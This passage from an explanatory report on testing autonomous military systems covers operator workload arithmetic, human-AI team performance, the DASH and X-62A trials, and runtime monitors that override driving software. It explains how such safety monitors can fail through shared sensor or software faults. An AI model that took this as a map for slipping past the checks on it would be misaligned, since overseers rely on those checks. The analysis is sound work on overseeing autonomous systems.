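The same review covers 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. About three-quarters of them try to reduce the differences, mostly by making scenes, road users and sensor data more realistic. Nearly all (94%) report some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 report measures from more than one of the areas that matter, such as perception, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even measuring several areas doesn't establish which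 differences change a test's result. Greater realism is useful to a tester only if it makes the truck pass and fail in the same cases as it would on the road.

### A satellite that behaved as predicted

Simulations can match reality closely when conditions are favourable. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a neural network that steered a small satellite. The network had to keep a sensor pointed in a chosen direction, but turn it away whenever the Sun came within 45 degrees of the sensor's line of sight.

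The team began with thousands of runs in a simple simulation, including combinatorial tests and an automated search for failures. It then ran the network on the satellite's type of processor in ten tests, and added a physical control board and other hardware in eight more. The processor tests exposed an error in the steering commands and showed that the network was issuing new commands before the satellite had settled from the last one. The team had found neither problem through the thousands of simulation runs, which is a good argument for adding real components before the final test.

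In orbit, the satellite avoided the Sun and behaved much as the ground tests had indicated. Its simulated and actual orientations typically differed by less than 5 degrees, and differed most just after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit.

That conclusion is fair for this task, but it may not extend to a truck in a village. A satellite's motion follows well-understood physics, and the experiment did not involve interpreting camera images or dealing with other vehicles. The published comparison also covers only one scenario, and the team produced it after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position and motion, which nobody could have known precisely beforehand. It therefore tests whether the simulator reproduces the physics when given the right inputs. Predicting a mission in advance is harder, and the team regards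 ground tests as a guide to trends and likely limits.

### How far simulation can replace live tests

The Pentagon's guidebook advises using simulation to complement live testing, not replace it. DOT&E similarly wants validated simulations to "augment live events". Yet the guidebook also promotes simulation to save money on prototypes and physical tests, so the practical disagreement is about how many live trials to keep.

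The best argument for keeping fewer live tests is that some are impossible or indefensible. It would be wrong to measure how often a truck injures people by waiting for it to do so, and a test range cannot reproduce the first night of a war against a major power. DOT&E wants the Navy and Air Force to add more aircraft, weapons and emitters to their Joint Simulation Environment because real ranges lack enough realistic threats and some tactics are too secret to use in the open. If officials rejected all evidence from simulation, they would have almost no evidence on which to base decisions about such conditions.

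The conditions that most need simulation usually have the least live data to check it against. A detailed simulation of an enemy's air defences may still be wrong about how the enemy uses them. Funding is another obstacle. The Missile Defense Agency needs a detailed simulation of its whole defensive system because safety and cost limit live testing, but funding for the project ended in fiscal 2024.

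Judging each part of a simulation by the live evidence that supports it seems more useful than a blanket rule for or against simulation. For the example truck, simulated braking could replace most live braking trials once the model has matched live results on several surfaces and with several loads. The swerve rate has to come from traffic records or observation on the unit's own roads. There may be no trustworthy estimate of how often an enemy will deliberately confuse the truck's sensors, so testers could report a range of results under several stated assumptions instead of a single failure rate. If the worst plausible assumption gives a rate the buyer can't accept, it makes sense to leave those conditions out of the operating envelope until someone can test them live.

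## Testing the operator and the machine together

A soldier who supervises four trucks may be busy with one when another stops, and separate tests of the operator and the truck would miss the resulting delay. Simulated operators often respond promptly, as do engineers who each look after a single prototype. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* also points out that people and machines are likely to behave differently once they interact. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), Zacharias, then chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, recommended testing the team itself as the system.

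### One operator, four trucks or eight

Suppose each truck requests help three times per hour of driving, and the operator takes four minutes to handle each request. If she oversees only one truck, it never waits for her, but with several, a truck may have to wait while she finishes with another.

Queueing theory gives the average wait. Let N be the number of trucks, a the average driving time between requests (20 minutes) and s the average time she spends on a request (4 minutes). Assume that both times vary at random and follow exponential distributions, and that she handles one request at a time. With r = s/a = 0.2, the share of the time when no truck needs her is

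p₀ = 1 / [1 + Nr + N(N − 1)r² + … + N!rᴺ]

and the average wait before she turns to a truck is

wait = Ns / (1 − p₀) − a − s

For four trucks, the sum in brackets is 2.51, so she is free 39.8% of the time. The wait is 16/0.602 − 24, or about 2.6 minutes.

| Trucks | Average wait | Share of time the operator is busy | Average number of trucks driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 minutes | 17% | 0.8 |
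| 2 | 0.7 minutes | 32% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.6 minutes | 60% | 3.0 |
| 8 | 10.4 minutes | 93% | 4.6 |

Doubling the fleet from four trucks to eight makes each wait four times as long and increases driving by only about 55%. Testing a single truck would not show this, no matter how many missions the test covered.

Even with four trucks, the operator can't meet the handover claim, which requires a correct response within 30 seconds to 95% of requests. When a truck asks for help, she is free only 53% of the time, and she reaches about 57% of requests within 30 seconds, so she would miss the target even if she never made a mistake. She could meet it with four trucks only if she finished the average request in about 40 seconds, or if each truck asked for help no more than about once every three and a half hours of driving.

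A better screen may therefore improve the team's performance more than better driving software would. If it cut the operator's time per request from four minutes to two, the average wait with eight trucks would be 2.2 minutes, which is shorter than the current wait with four trucks.

The formula is optimistic in assuming that the trucks run into trouble independently. If a rain shower makes all four stop at once, the last one waits 12 minutes on average. Testers should use the formula to decide which combinations of trucks and requests to try, then test those combinations with real operators.

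### What to measure, and where each measure misleads

The most important results are still deliveries and harmful failures. Four other measures help explain why a team succeeds or fails.

**Situation awareness** is how well a person understands what is going on around her. The Department of Defense guidebook divides it into perceiving the situation, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. In a simulator, testers can freeze the action at a random moment, blank the screens and ask the operator where truck 3 is, why it stopped and which truck will need her attention next. They compare her answers with the simulator's records.

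Testers can't pause traffic on a real road to question the operator, and the questions teach her what to watch. She may also score badly on facts she could look up at a glance, yet still do the job well. Asking her how aware she felt is worse, because a person who missed something usually doesn't know she missed it.

**Workload** is the effort that a task demands. Testers commonly measure it with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, on which the operator rates mental demand, time pressure, frustration and three other factors. They can also give the operator a small extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and measure how much more slowly she responds as the main task gets harder. Testers can track heart rate and pupil size continuously, but heat, fear and bright light affect them too.

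Average workload over a shift can hide the ten minutes when three trucks stopped at once. Low workload can also be a problem, because an operator with little to do may stop paying attention.

**Takeover time** runs from the machine's request until the person is in control. Testers must define the end point carefully, because an operator may grab the controls within two seconds and need another ten to understand what she is looking at. They should also record whether she did the right thing. Suppose the limit is 30 seconds, and she takes over nine times in 10 seconds and once in 100. Her average is 19 seconds, but she met the limit only 90% of the time. Testing can also make people quicker, because a volunteer who expects five handovers in an hour is ready for them, unlike a corporal near the end of a quiet night.

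**Appropriate reliance** requires two acceptance rates, one for the cases where the machine was right and one for those where it was wrong. Suppose the truck proposes 200 detours around obstacles, of which 160 are sound and 40 are not, and an operator approves or rejects each one:

| | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | All proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 152 of 160 (95%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 80% |
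| Operator B | 128 of 160 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 80% |

Both operators accept 80% of the proposals, but B accepts good and bad ones equally often. A tester who recorded only the overall acceptance rate, or asked both operators how much they trusted the truck, could easily miss the difference.

To calculate separate rates for sound and unsound proposals, testers need to know which proposals were sound, and they need enough unsound ones. If the truck is wrong only once in 100 proposals, 200 proposals will contain about two errors. Testers can plant more, but an operator who sees frequent errors becomes more suspicious than she would be in service. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists reduced vigilance after many accurate outputs as one danger of poorly designed collaboration. A test full of planted errors will therefore tend to overstate how well the operator catches errors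 in service. Testers can instead let her work several shifts at the real error rate and plant a single error late in the last one, though this yields only one result per operator.

Larwood and colleagues suggest that operators be monitored after fielding, to catch unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. This takes little effort, but if an operator starts approving every detour within two seconds, a supervisor still has to find out whether the truck has improved or the operator has stopped checking.

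The person's role determines which measures deserve the most effort. The guidebook advises that if she must approve each action, testers should concentrate on whether the display lets her make an informed decision. If she only supervises, they should check that the machine detects trouble and alerts her, and that she responds effectively. The truck's operator does both at different times, so the tests have to cover both.

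### Why 120 trials may be worth only 32

People are expensive to test, so testers may recruit only a few and use each of them many times. If 12 operators each handle 10 staged requests, the test produces 120 results, but results from the same operator tend to be similar because someone who is quick or confused will be that way in most trials.

Statisticians describe this resemblance with the within-operator correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between operators. With k operators and m trials each, the equivalent number of independent trials is approximately

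km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.3, the 120 trials are worth 120/3.7, or about 32 independent trials. Running more trials with the same 12 operators barely helps. At 100 trials each, they would produce 1,200 results worth about 39 independent ones, and no number of trials could raise that above 12/0.3, or 40. Recruiting more operators helps much more. Forty operators with three trials each would also produce 120 results, but these would be worth 75 independent ones.

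Supporting the handover claim takes 59 independent requests without a failure. The formula is only a rough guide for pass-or-fail results, but it suggests that 12 operators would not be enough, however many trials each one completed. At 10 trials each, the testers would need about 22 operators. If operators work in crews of three, each crew counts as one operator, so the testers would need about 66 people.

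ρ isn't known before the test, but a small pilot can give a rough estimate. It is probably higher for habits, such as whether a person checks the camera before approving a detour, than for results that depend mostly on the road. Operators also improve during a test, so their first and tenth trials measure different levels of skill. Zacharias recommended emphasising training and teaming before the test, which reduces this problem. But the training should match what ordinary soldiers will get, or the tested team will be better than the one in the field.

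### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. On 2 April, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery's own equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was not fully working. Some of the battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They believed a missile was heading for them and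 had about a minute to decide what to do.

The crew were fully trained, but the board found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, and not on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. If nearly every alarm in an exercise is real, the exercise can measure how often a crew accepts the machine's judgement when it is right, but not how often they accept a false alarm, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did.

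A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot had performed well against Iraqi missiles. It said the system operated largely automatically and crews had been trained to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up. In 2003, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, so even a very small chance of misidentifying any one aircraft could lead to a death. The task force also noted that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many earlier exercises.

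The case is good evidence that a trained crew does not automatically correct a machine's mistakes, but weaker evidence that a better team test would have prevented the deaths. Equipment failures and missing communications also contributed, and the Pentagon had already seen one of the main faults and had not fixed it.

### How teams compare with people or AI alone

An operator and a machine together can perform worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

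The result depended heavily on who was better to start with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns, with the same type of participants, the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
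|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. This fits the numbers, since people who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the data, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, this time by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

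The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. The update is still persuasive because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand on an almost entirely different set of studies. A more serious limit is that only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the person improved on the machine's performance or worsened it. A tester who wants to know has to test the operator alone, the machine alone and the two together.

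The comparison is somewhat unfair to teams. The better of two noisy averages tends to look better than it really is, and a buyer may not know in advance whether the person or the machine will do better alone. If law or policy rules out using the machine alone, teams should be compared with the person alone, whom they usually outperform.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to a supply truck. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The truck drives itself and calls for help with particular problems, which is closer to a division of labour. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those three showed a small average gain over the better of the two working alone, but it could easily have been chance. The 2026 update also found better results where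 people and AI divided the work, though those studies may also differ in other ways.

The two analyses had different results on AI explanations. In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained its output or stated its confidence made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, gains over people working alone were larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation. A programme that plans to rely on explanations should therefore test its own operators with and without them.

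### The Air Force's trials of planning aids

The US Air Force has tried AI planning aids with military crews in a series of two-week events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Company and military programmers watch crews work, build software to help them and measure the result. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing told the Dayton Daily News that the first event, in spring 2025, cut average decision time sevenfold (*Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*).

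In the second experiment, that summer, the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software, which is the right way to test whether it helps. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams and was about as accurate.

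Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the crews took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options wouldn't have worked. For example, it might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Claude concluded that people would have to check the software's options for the foreseeable future. His ten-to-three ratio is far from the official 30 to one, so the two figures may measure different things.

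In the third trial, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned courses of action for problems such as protecting a disabled ship. They took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid, according to the Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The best software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of its options met the same standard.

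These numbers compare people with software, so they don't measure how well the two work as a team. The comparison also favoured the software in several ways, as Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems under time pressure, with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they normally use. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing material so its software could read it. The 97% is the best score among several tools, and the published accounts give no average for the rest. But people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people in a real crisis would also be stressed and short of time.

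Nothing published from the trial shows how well an officer chooses among the software's options. If she judges plans about as poorly as the crews made them, she could reject good options and bring the result below 97%, as people did with the hotel reviews. But judging a finished plan may be easier than making one, and then she would raise the result. The Air Force could find out by giving the same problems to crews alone, the software alone and crews with the software, and recording how often officers accept valid and invalid options.

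Henley reports that the crews' trust in the software rose during the trial. One lieutenant said she trusted it more because some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions". Her reaction is reasonable, but rising trust is good only if people keep rejecting the bad options. People can also trust a system too little. The War Zone reports that in earlier tests by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

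Later trials have added more evidence about speed than about judgement. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that, after a larger event in May 2026, Ohlund said early trends again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. Researchers have measured the operators' workload since at least the second trial, but the public accounts give no figures. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions workload data from a later trial, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, but gives no numbers.

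Frost told the Dayton newspaper that human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working alone. The trials haven't yet shown this, and the average result in the two large analyses was the opposite. The prediction may still come true, since the software is new and the crews had only days to learn it.

### Machines that estimate the operator's state

Some machines adjust their behaviour to the person they work with. The truck's software might use an eye tracker at the operator's desk to judge whether she is overloaded and, if she is, delay any request that can wait. The guidebook's list of teaming risks includes a machine failing to sense or anticipate what its human teammates are doing. The guidebook also recommends tests that account for stress, workload and fatigue.

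Even if such an estimate sounds accurate, most of its warnings can be false. Suppose the operator is overloaded 5% of the time, and the software detects 90% of those moments but wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 moments, it flags 45 of the 50 in which she is overloaded and 95 of the 950 in which she isn't. About two-thirds of its warnings are false, and each false warning leaves a truck parked unnecessarily.

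The estimate is hard to check because overload cannot be measured directly. Testers can create the state on purpose, by giving the operator extra work, testing her at the end of a night shift or calling her away from the desk, and see whether the software detects it. They should test people whose data was not used to build the software, because an eye tracker tuned on a dozen young engineers may misread a sergeant who wears glasses.

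Acting on the workload estimate also changes the operator's workload. If the software delays requests whenever she looks busy, the delayed requests may all arrive as soon as she relaxes and overload her again. Replaying recorded eye movements won't reveal this loop, because the operator in a recording can't react to what the software does. Testers need to run shifts with live operators, with the feature on for some and off for others, and compare deliveries, waiting times and errors.

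Testers should also make the estimate wrong on purpose. If the software estimates that an absent operator is at her desk, the truck should stay safely parked when nobody answers. A team that works only when the estimate is right needs far more evidence that the estimate is accurate than one that just slows down when the estimate is wrong.

### Why a team's results age

Operators learn how a machine tends to behave. After a month, a truck's operator may know that it misjudges puddles at dusk, so she checks its proposals carefully in those conditions and approves the others with little scrutiny. Meanwhile, the developers change the truck's software, partly in response to what operators did. Because the operator and the software each adapt to the other, an earlier test result may no longer describe how they perform together.

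An update can make the machine better and the team worse. Suppose release 12 makes an unsound proposal 10% of the time, always near puddles at dusk, and the operator catches 90% of these errors. Unsound proposals then get past her 1% of the time. Release 13 halves the truck's error rate to 5%, but only half of the remaining errors involve puddles. The rest involve fallen branches, which she has learned not to worry about, and she catches only 10% of those:

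| | Release 12 | Release 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors near puddles | 10% | 2.5% |
| Errors near branches | 0% | 2.5% |
| Puddle errors she misses | 1% | 0.25% |
| Branch errors she misses | 0% | 2.25% |
| Total errors that get past her | 1% | 2.5% |

Although the updated truck makes half as many mistakes, two and a half times as many get past the operator. She would probably learn about the branches eventually, but only after some mistakes had consequences. A test of the software alone would have supported the update, and a test with newly trained operators might have too, because they would have had no old habits to mislead them.

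Testers can look for this problem before a release by running both versions on the same recorded missions, picking out the cases where only the new version makes a mistake, and presenting those cases to experienced operators. This takes far fewer trials than repeating the whole team test. Trainers also learn what to warn people about.

Some machines may change without a new release because their software keeps learning in service, though the guidebook says this is not yet widespread. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. That could be a sensible lesson, or it could keep the vehicle off every dirt road, and the change may be barely noticeable. The guidebook notes that test results for such a system describe it only at the time of the test.

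How much operators rely on a machine can change even when its software stays the same. A two-week trial can record rising confidence in a new tool, but it can't show whether the same crew will still check the tool's work after six months without an obvious error. Units also rotate, so the tested operators may have left by then. The reliance measurements therefore need repeating once the team has settled into its routine, with the operators who are then using the machine.

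### Can supervision make up for thin machine testing?

Officials often answer doubts about a machine by promising that a person will supervise it. Arithmetic gives this argument some support. Suppose 400 clean missions, with nobody stepping in, have shown that the example truck's failure rate is below about 0.75%, when the limit is 0.1%. The team meets the limit if an operator prevents at least 87% of the harmful failures. Testers could show this at 95% confidence by staging dangerous failures and having operators prevent 22 in a row, provided the results were independent. Two 95% claims guarantee only 90% confidence together, so both tests should be somewhat longer, but the total is still far below the 2,995 missions that the truck would need without an operator.

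The saving depends on the operator being able to step in. While one truck is driving, she is free of requests from the other three only 53% of the time. If she prevents 95% of failures when she is free and none when she is busy, she prevents about half of them overall. The demonstrated failure rate then falls from 0.75% to about 0.37%, which is still nearly four times the limit. This estimate is optimistic, because even when she is free she has four trucks to watch. A test with one operator per truck would have measured the 95% but not the effect of having her supervise four.

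Some failures happen too fast for a remote operator to do much. At full speed, the truck reaches a person 30 metres ahead in under three seconds, so its own braking needs full testing whether or not somebody is watching. Other failures never reach the operator, because the truck requests help only when its software detects a problem. She may also see the road through the same camera that gave the software a misleading image, just as the Patriot crew worked from the software's classification of the Tornado.

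Testers can stage only the failures they have thought of, but supervision is meant to handle the ones nobody foresaw. An operator who prevents 22 familiar failures in a row may still miss an unfamiliar one.

Supervision can replace more of the machine testing when decisions are slow and reversible. If the truck reliably parks and waits whenever it is unsure, the operator has time to look around and can ask a soldier nearby. An officer with a planning aid may have several minutes to check an option before anyone acts on it, but not if there are too many options. In the Air Force's second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, for about 20 problems. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to check one tool's output. In practice, the software has to choose which options she sees, so testers have to examine how it chooses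 as well.

The supervisor also has to be good at spotting the machine's mistakes, and the experiments suggest this is most likely when she is better at the task than the machine. As the software improves, it makes fewer errors and she gets less practice at catching them. Supervision will therefore probably be able to replace less machine testing as the machine gets better, even though a long record without accidents will make officials more willing to rely on it.

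## Limiting what untested behaviour can do

A runtime monitor is a simple piece of software that watches the example truck's driving software and takes over when the truck is about to cross a limit. It can react in a fraction of a second, whereas a remote operator can do little in the three seconds before the truck reaches a person 30 metres ahead. Engineers build the monitor separately and keep it simple enough to check thoroughly. They then need less evidence about the driving software, because its mistakes can do less harm.

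### From a proposed action to a safe fallback

F-16 fighters have carried such a system since 2014 to stop them flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

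The same arrangement works when software is in control instead of a pilot. Many times a second, the truck's driving software proposes an action, such as continuing at 40 kilometres an hour. The monitor predicts whether the truck could do this for one more instant, then brake hard and still stop in time. If so, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, it switches to a safe action, which for the truck is braking.

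Suppose the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to react. If v is the truck's speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration under braking, the truck needs a distance of

vt + v²/2a

At full speed that is 3.3 metres plus 14 metres, so the monitor has to act while an obstacle is still 17.3 metres away. The driving software needed just over 30 metres. The monitor needs less because it only has to detect that something solid is in the way, without identifying it.

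The monitor has to act while the fallback would still work, because waiting until the truck breaks a limit would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Engineers can calculate the safe combinations of speed and distance beforehand, or have the monitor simulate the fallback each time it checks. Live simulation copes better with complicated vehicles and changing surroundings, but its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they run.

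A monitor can also ask the driving software for another plan before using the fallback. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the monitor reports which limit the first plan would break and uses the fallback only if the second plan also fails the check.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that software meets its specification for every input the proof's assumptions allow, including inputs that nobody has tested. According to Bansal and colleagues, such proofs do not scale to the large neural networks in modern self-driving software, but a monitor can be small enough to verify.

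In their proof about the monitor, they assume that any action its check approves respects the limits, that the vehicle starts in a safe state, and that the fallback leads from any safe state to another. The vehicle can only follow the first plan, follow the second plan or use the fallback. It follows a plan only if the check has approved it, and the fallback is safe by assumption, so every action respects the limits.

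This argument doesn't depend on how the driving software works, so the proof holds for release 13 of the truck's software as well as for release 12, and engineers don't have to redo it every four weeks. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major benefit, but add that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the software it guards.

A proof can also help set the operating envelope. The monitor in *Synergistic Simplex* finds obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It provably detects any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the method. Suppose the truck's lidar is certain to detect anything whose height is at least 10 centimetres plus 1 centimetre for every metre of distance. It might then miss a 20-centimetre log until the log is 10 metres away. The truck can stop within 10 metres only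 below about 29 kilometres an hour, so a buyer worried about logs would have to lower the speed limit of 40 kilometres an hour.

Engineers don't always have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) have the monitor check the fallback while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks steer groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

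### What the proof leaves open

The proof's assumptions still need ordinary testing. For example, engineers may have set the wrong limits. If wet gravel lengthens the truck's braking distance from 14 metres to 20, a monitor that triggers the brakes when an obstacle is 17.3 metres away will work as designed, but the truck will still hit the obstacle at about 22 kilometres an hour. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends runtime monitoring but calls it a significant challenge to define the safety boundary and check it in real time. It also warns that the monitor itself needs verification and validation.

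The sensors may also be wrong. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles don't move. They point out that the guarantee still applies to obstacles moving away from the vehicle, which makes it useful on a motorway with a central barrier, but they regard crossing traffic as an open problem. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a person who walks into the truck's path, although protecting people in that situation is the main reason for having a monitor.

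Finally, a fallback that is usually safe may be dangerous in some places. A truck can usually stop safely, but not on a railway crossing or halfway through a ford, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land. Its engineers had to consider that it might hit something and, in the worst case, start a fire or an explosion.

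### A monitor on the example truck

Suppose the driving software attempts a dangerous action on 1% of missions, and each would cause a harmful failure unless stopped. If the monitor stops 95% of these actions, harmful failures fall to 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000 missions, half the buyer's limit of 1 in 1,000. Testers could support the 95% figure by staging 59 dangerous actions and confirming that the monitor stops them all, instead of running 2,995 clean missions.

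This assumes that the monitor works equally well whatever caused the dangerous action. Suppose instead that a fifth of the dangerous actions come from sensor faults, such as mud on the lidar, that also blind the monitor. The monitor stops none of those and 95% of the rest, so the failure rate is

0.01 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.0024

That is one harmful failure in about 417 missions, more than twice the limit. Even if the monitor stopped every other dangerous action, the rate would still be 1 in 500. The result depends heavily on how many dangerous actions come from faults that the monitor shares:

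| Dangerous actions caused by shared faults | Dangerous actions the monitor misses | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1 in 2,000 missions |
| 5% | 9.75% | 1 in 1,026 missions |
| 20% | 24% | 1 in 417 missions |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1 in 190 missions |

Testers will miss this problem if they provoke dangerous actions only by feeding bad commands to a truck with clean sensors. They should also smear the lidar with mud, shine bright lights into the cameras and cut the power to each sensor. The truck could carry a separate radar for the monitor, or the monitor could stop the truck whenever its sensor readings look implausible. In the 20% case, such checks would have to catch more than 70% of the sensor faults to bring the truck within its limit.

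Shared software can have the same effect as shared sensors. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guarantee fails if the monitor uses information from a component that also feeds the obstacle detector it monitors. When the component and the detector are both faulty, the chance of unsafe driving is f₁f₃, where f₁ is the chance that a fault in the detector leads to unsafe driving and f₃ is the chance that a fault in the shared component spreads to the monitor. If f₁ and f₃ are each one half, the chance of unsafe driving is one in four. With a separate monitor, it would be zero.

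The monitor can use lane boundaries from the driving software because the lane detector and the obstacle detector don't use each other's results. It can then ignore obstacles well outside the vehicle's lane and brake less often. But the two detectors work from the same sensor data, so mud or low sun could cause errors in both. The proof treats them as independent because of how the software is connected, so a tester still has to find out whether they fail independently on a real road.

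The monitor also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original version of this design is safe only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the driving software, one crash could disable all three.

Making the monitor more cautious also has drawbacks. Suppose it stops the truck unnecessarily on 10% of missions, and one in 200 of these stops ends with another vehicle hitting the truck from behind. That adds one harmful failure per 2,000 missions. Even without shared faults, the total is then 1 in 1,000, and the claim requires fewer than that. Unnecessary stops also take up the operator's time. If each truck requests help four times per hour of driving instead of three, the average wait with four trucks rises from 2.6 minutes to 3.4.

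A new release can make the truck less safe even though the proof about the monitor still holds. If release 13 attempts dangerous actions on 3% of missions instead of 1%, the same monitor lets through one harmful failure in 667 missions. Testers should therefore log every dangerous action the software attempts. In 400 missions they would expect about four attempts at the old rate and twelve at the new one, so they could notice the change before it put many people at risk.

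### The X-62A dogfights

The US military has flown AI that nobody could fully verify in advance, and it did so by limiting the harm the AI could do. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified so software can fly it. AI agents began flying it in late 2022 under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. In September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against human pilots in other F-16s. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air.

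The team increased the danger gradually. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents taught themselves in "billions" of simulations, and live engagements began only after the simulations showed that the agents were routinely safe. The agents flew defensively first, then offensively. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour in nose-to-nose engagements.

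Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI independently, but never had to during the dogfights. If the two aircraft approached each other at 1,200 miles an hour, they were little more than a second apart at 2,000 feet. A pilot could hardly have prevented a collision by then reaching for a switch, so the gradual build-up probably contributed more to safety at close range.

Keeping the pilots' control separate also let the team change the software quickly. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers could load a revised agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, in earlier tests they switched between the algorithms of two research programmes in minutes and flew both within hours. Few programmes could change their flight-critical software that fast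 if they had to verify every version fully before flying it.

Kohler gives 21 as the total number of flights, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began. Completing 21 flights without a pilot taking over would show with 95% confidence only that takeovers are necessary on fewer than about 13% of flights, assuming the software stayed the same throughout.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the team had shown that machine learning "could be safely used to fly dynamic combat maneuvers", DefenseScoop (2024) reported. That is a fair conclusion for those manoeuvres with safety pilots aboard, but it gives little indication of whether the AI would win a battle. Officials refused to reveal who won the dogfights, and the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to demonstrate a way of testing AI agents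 safely.

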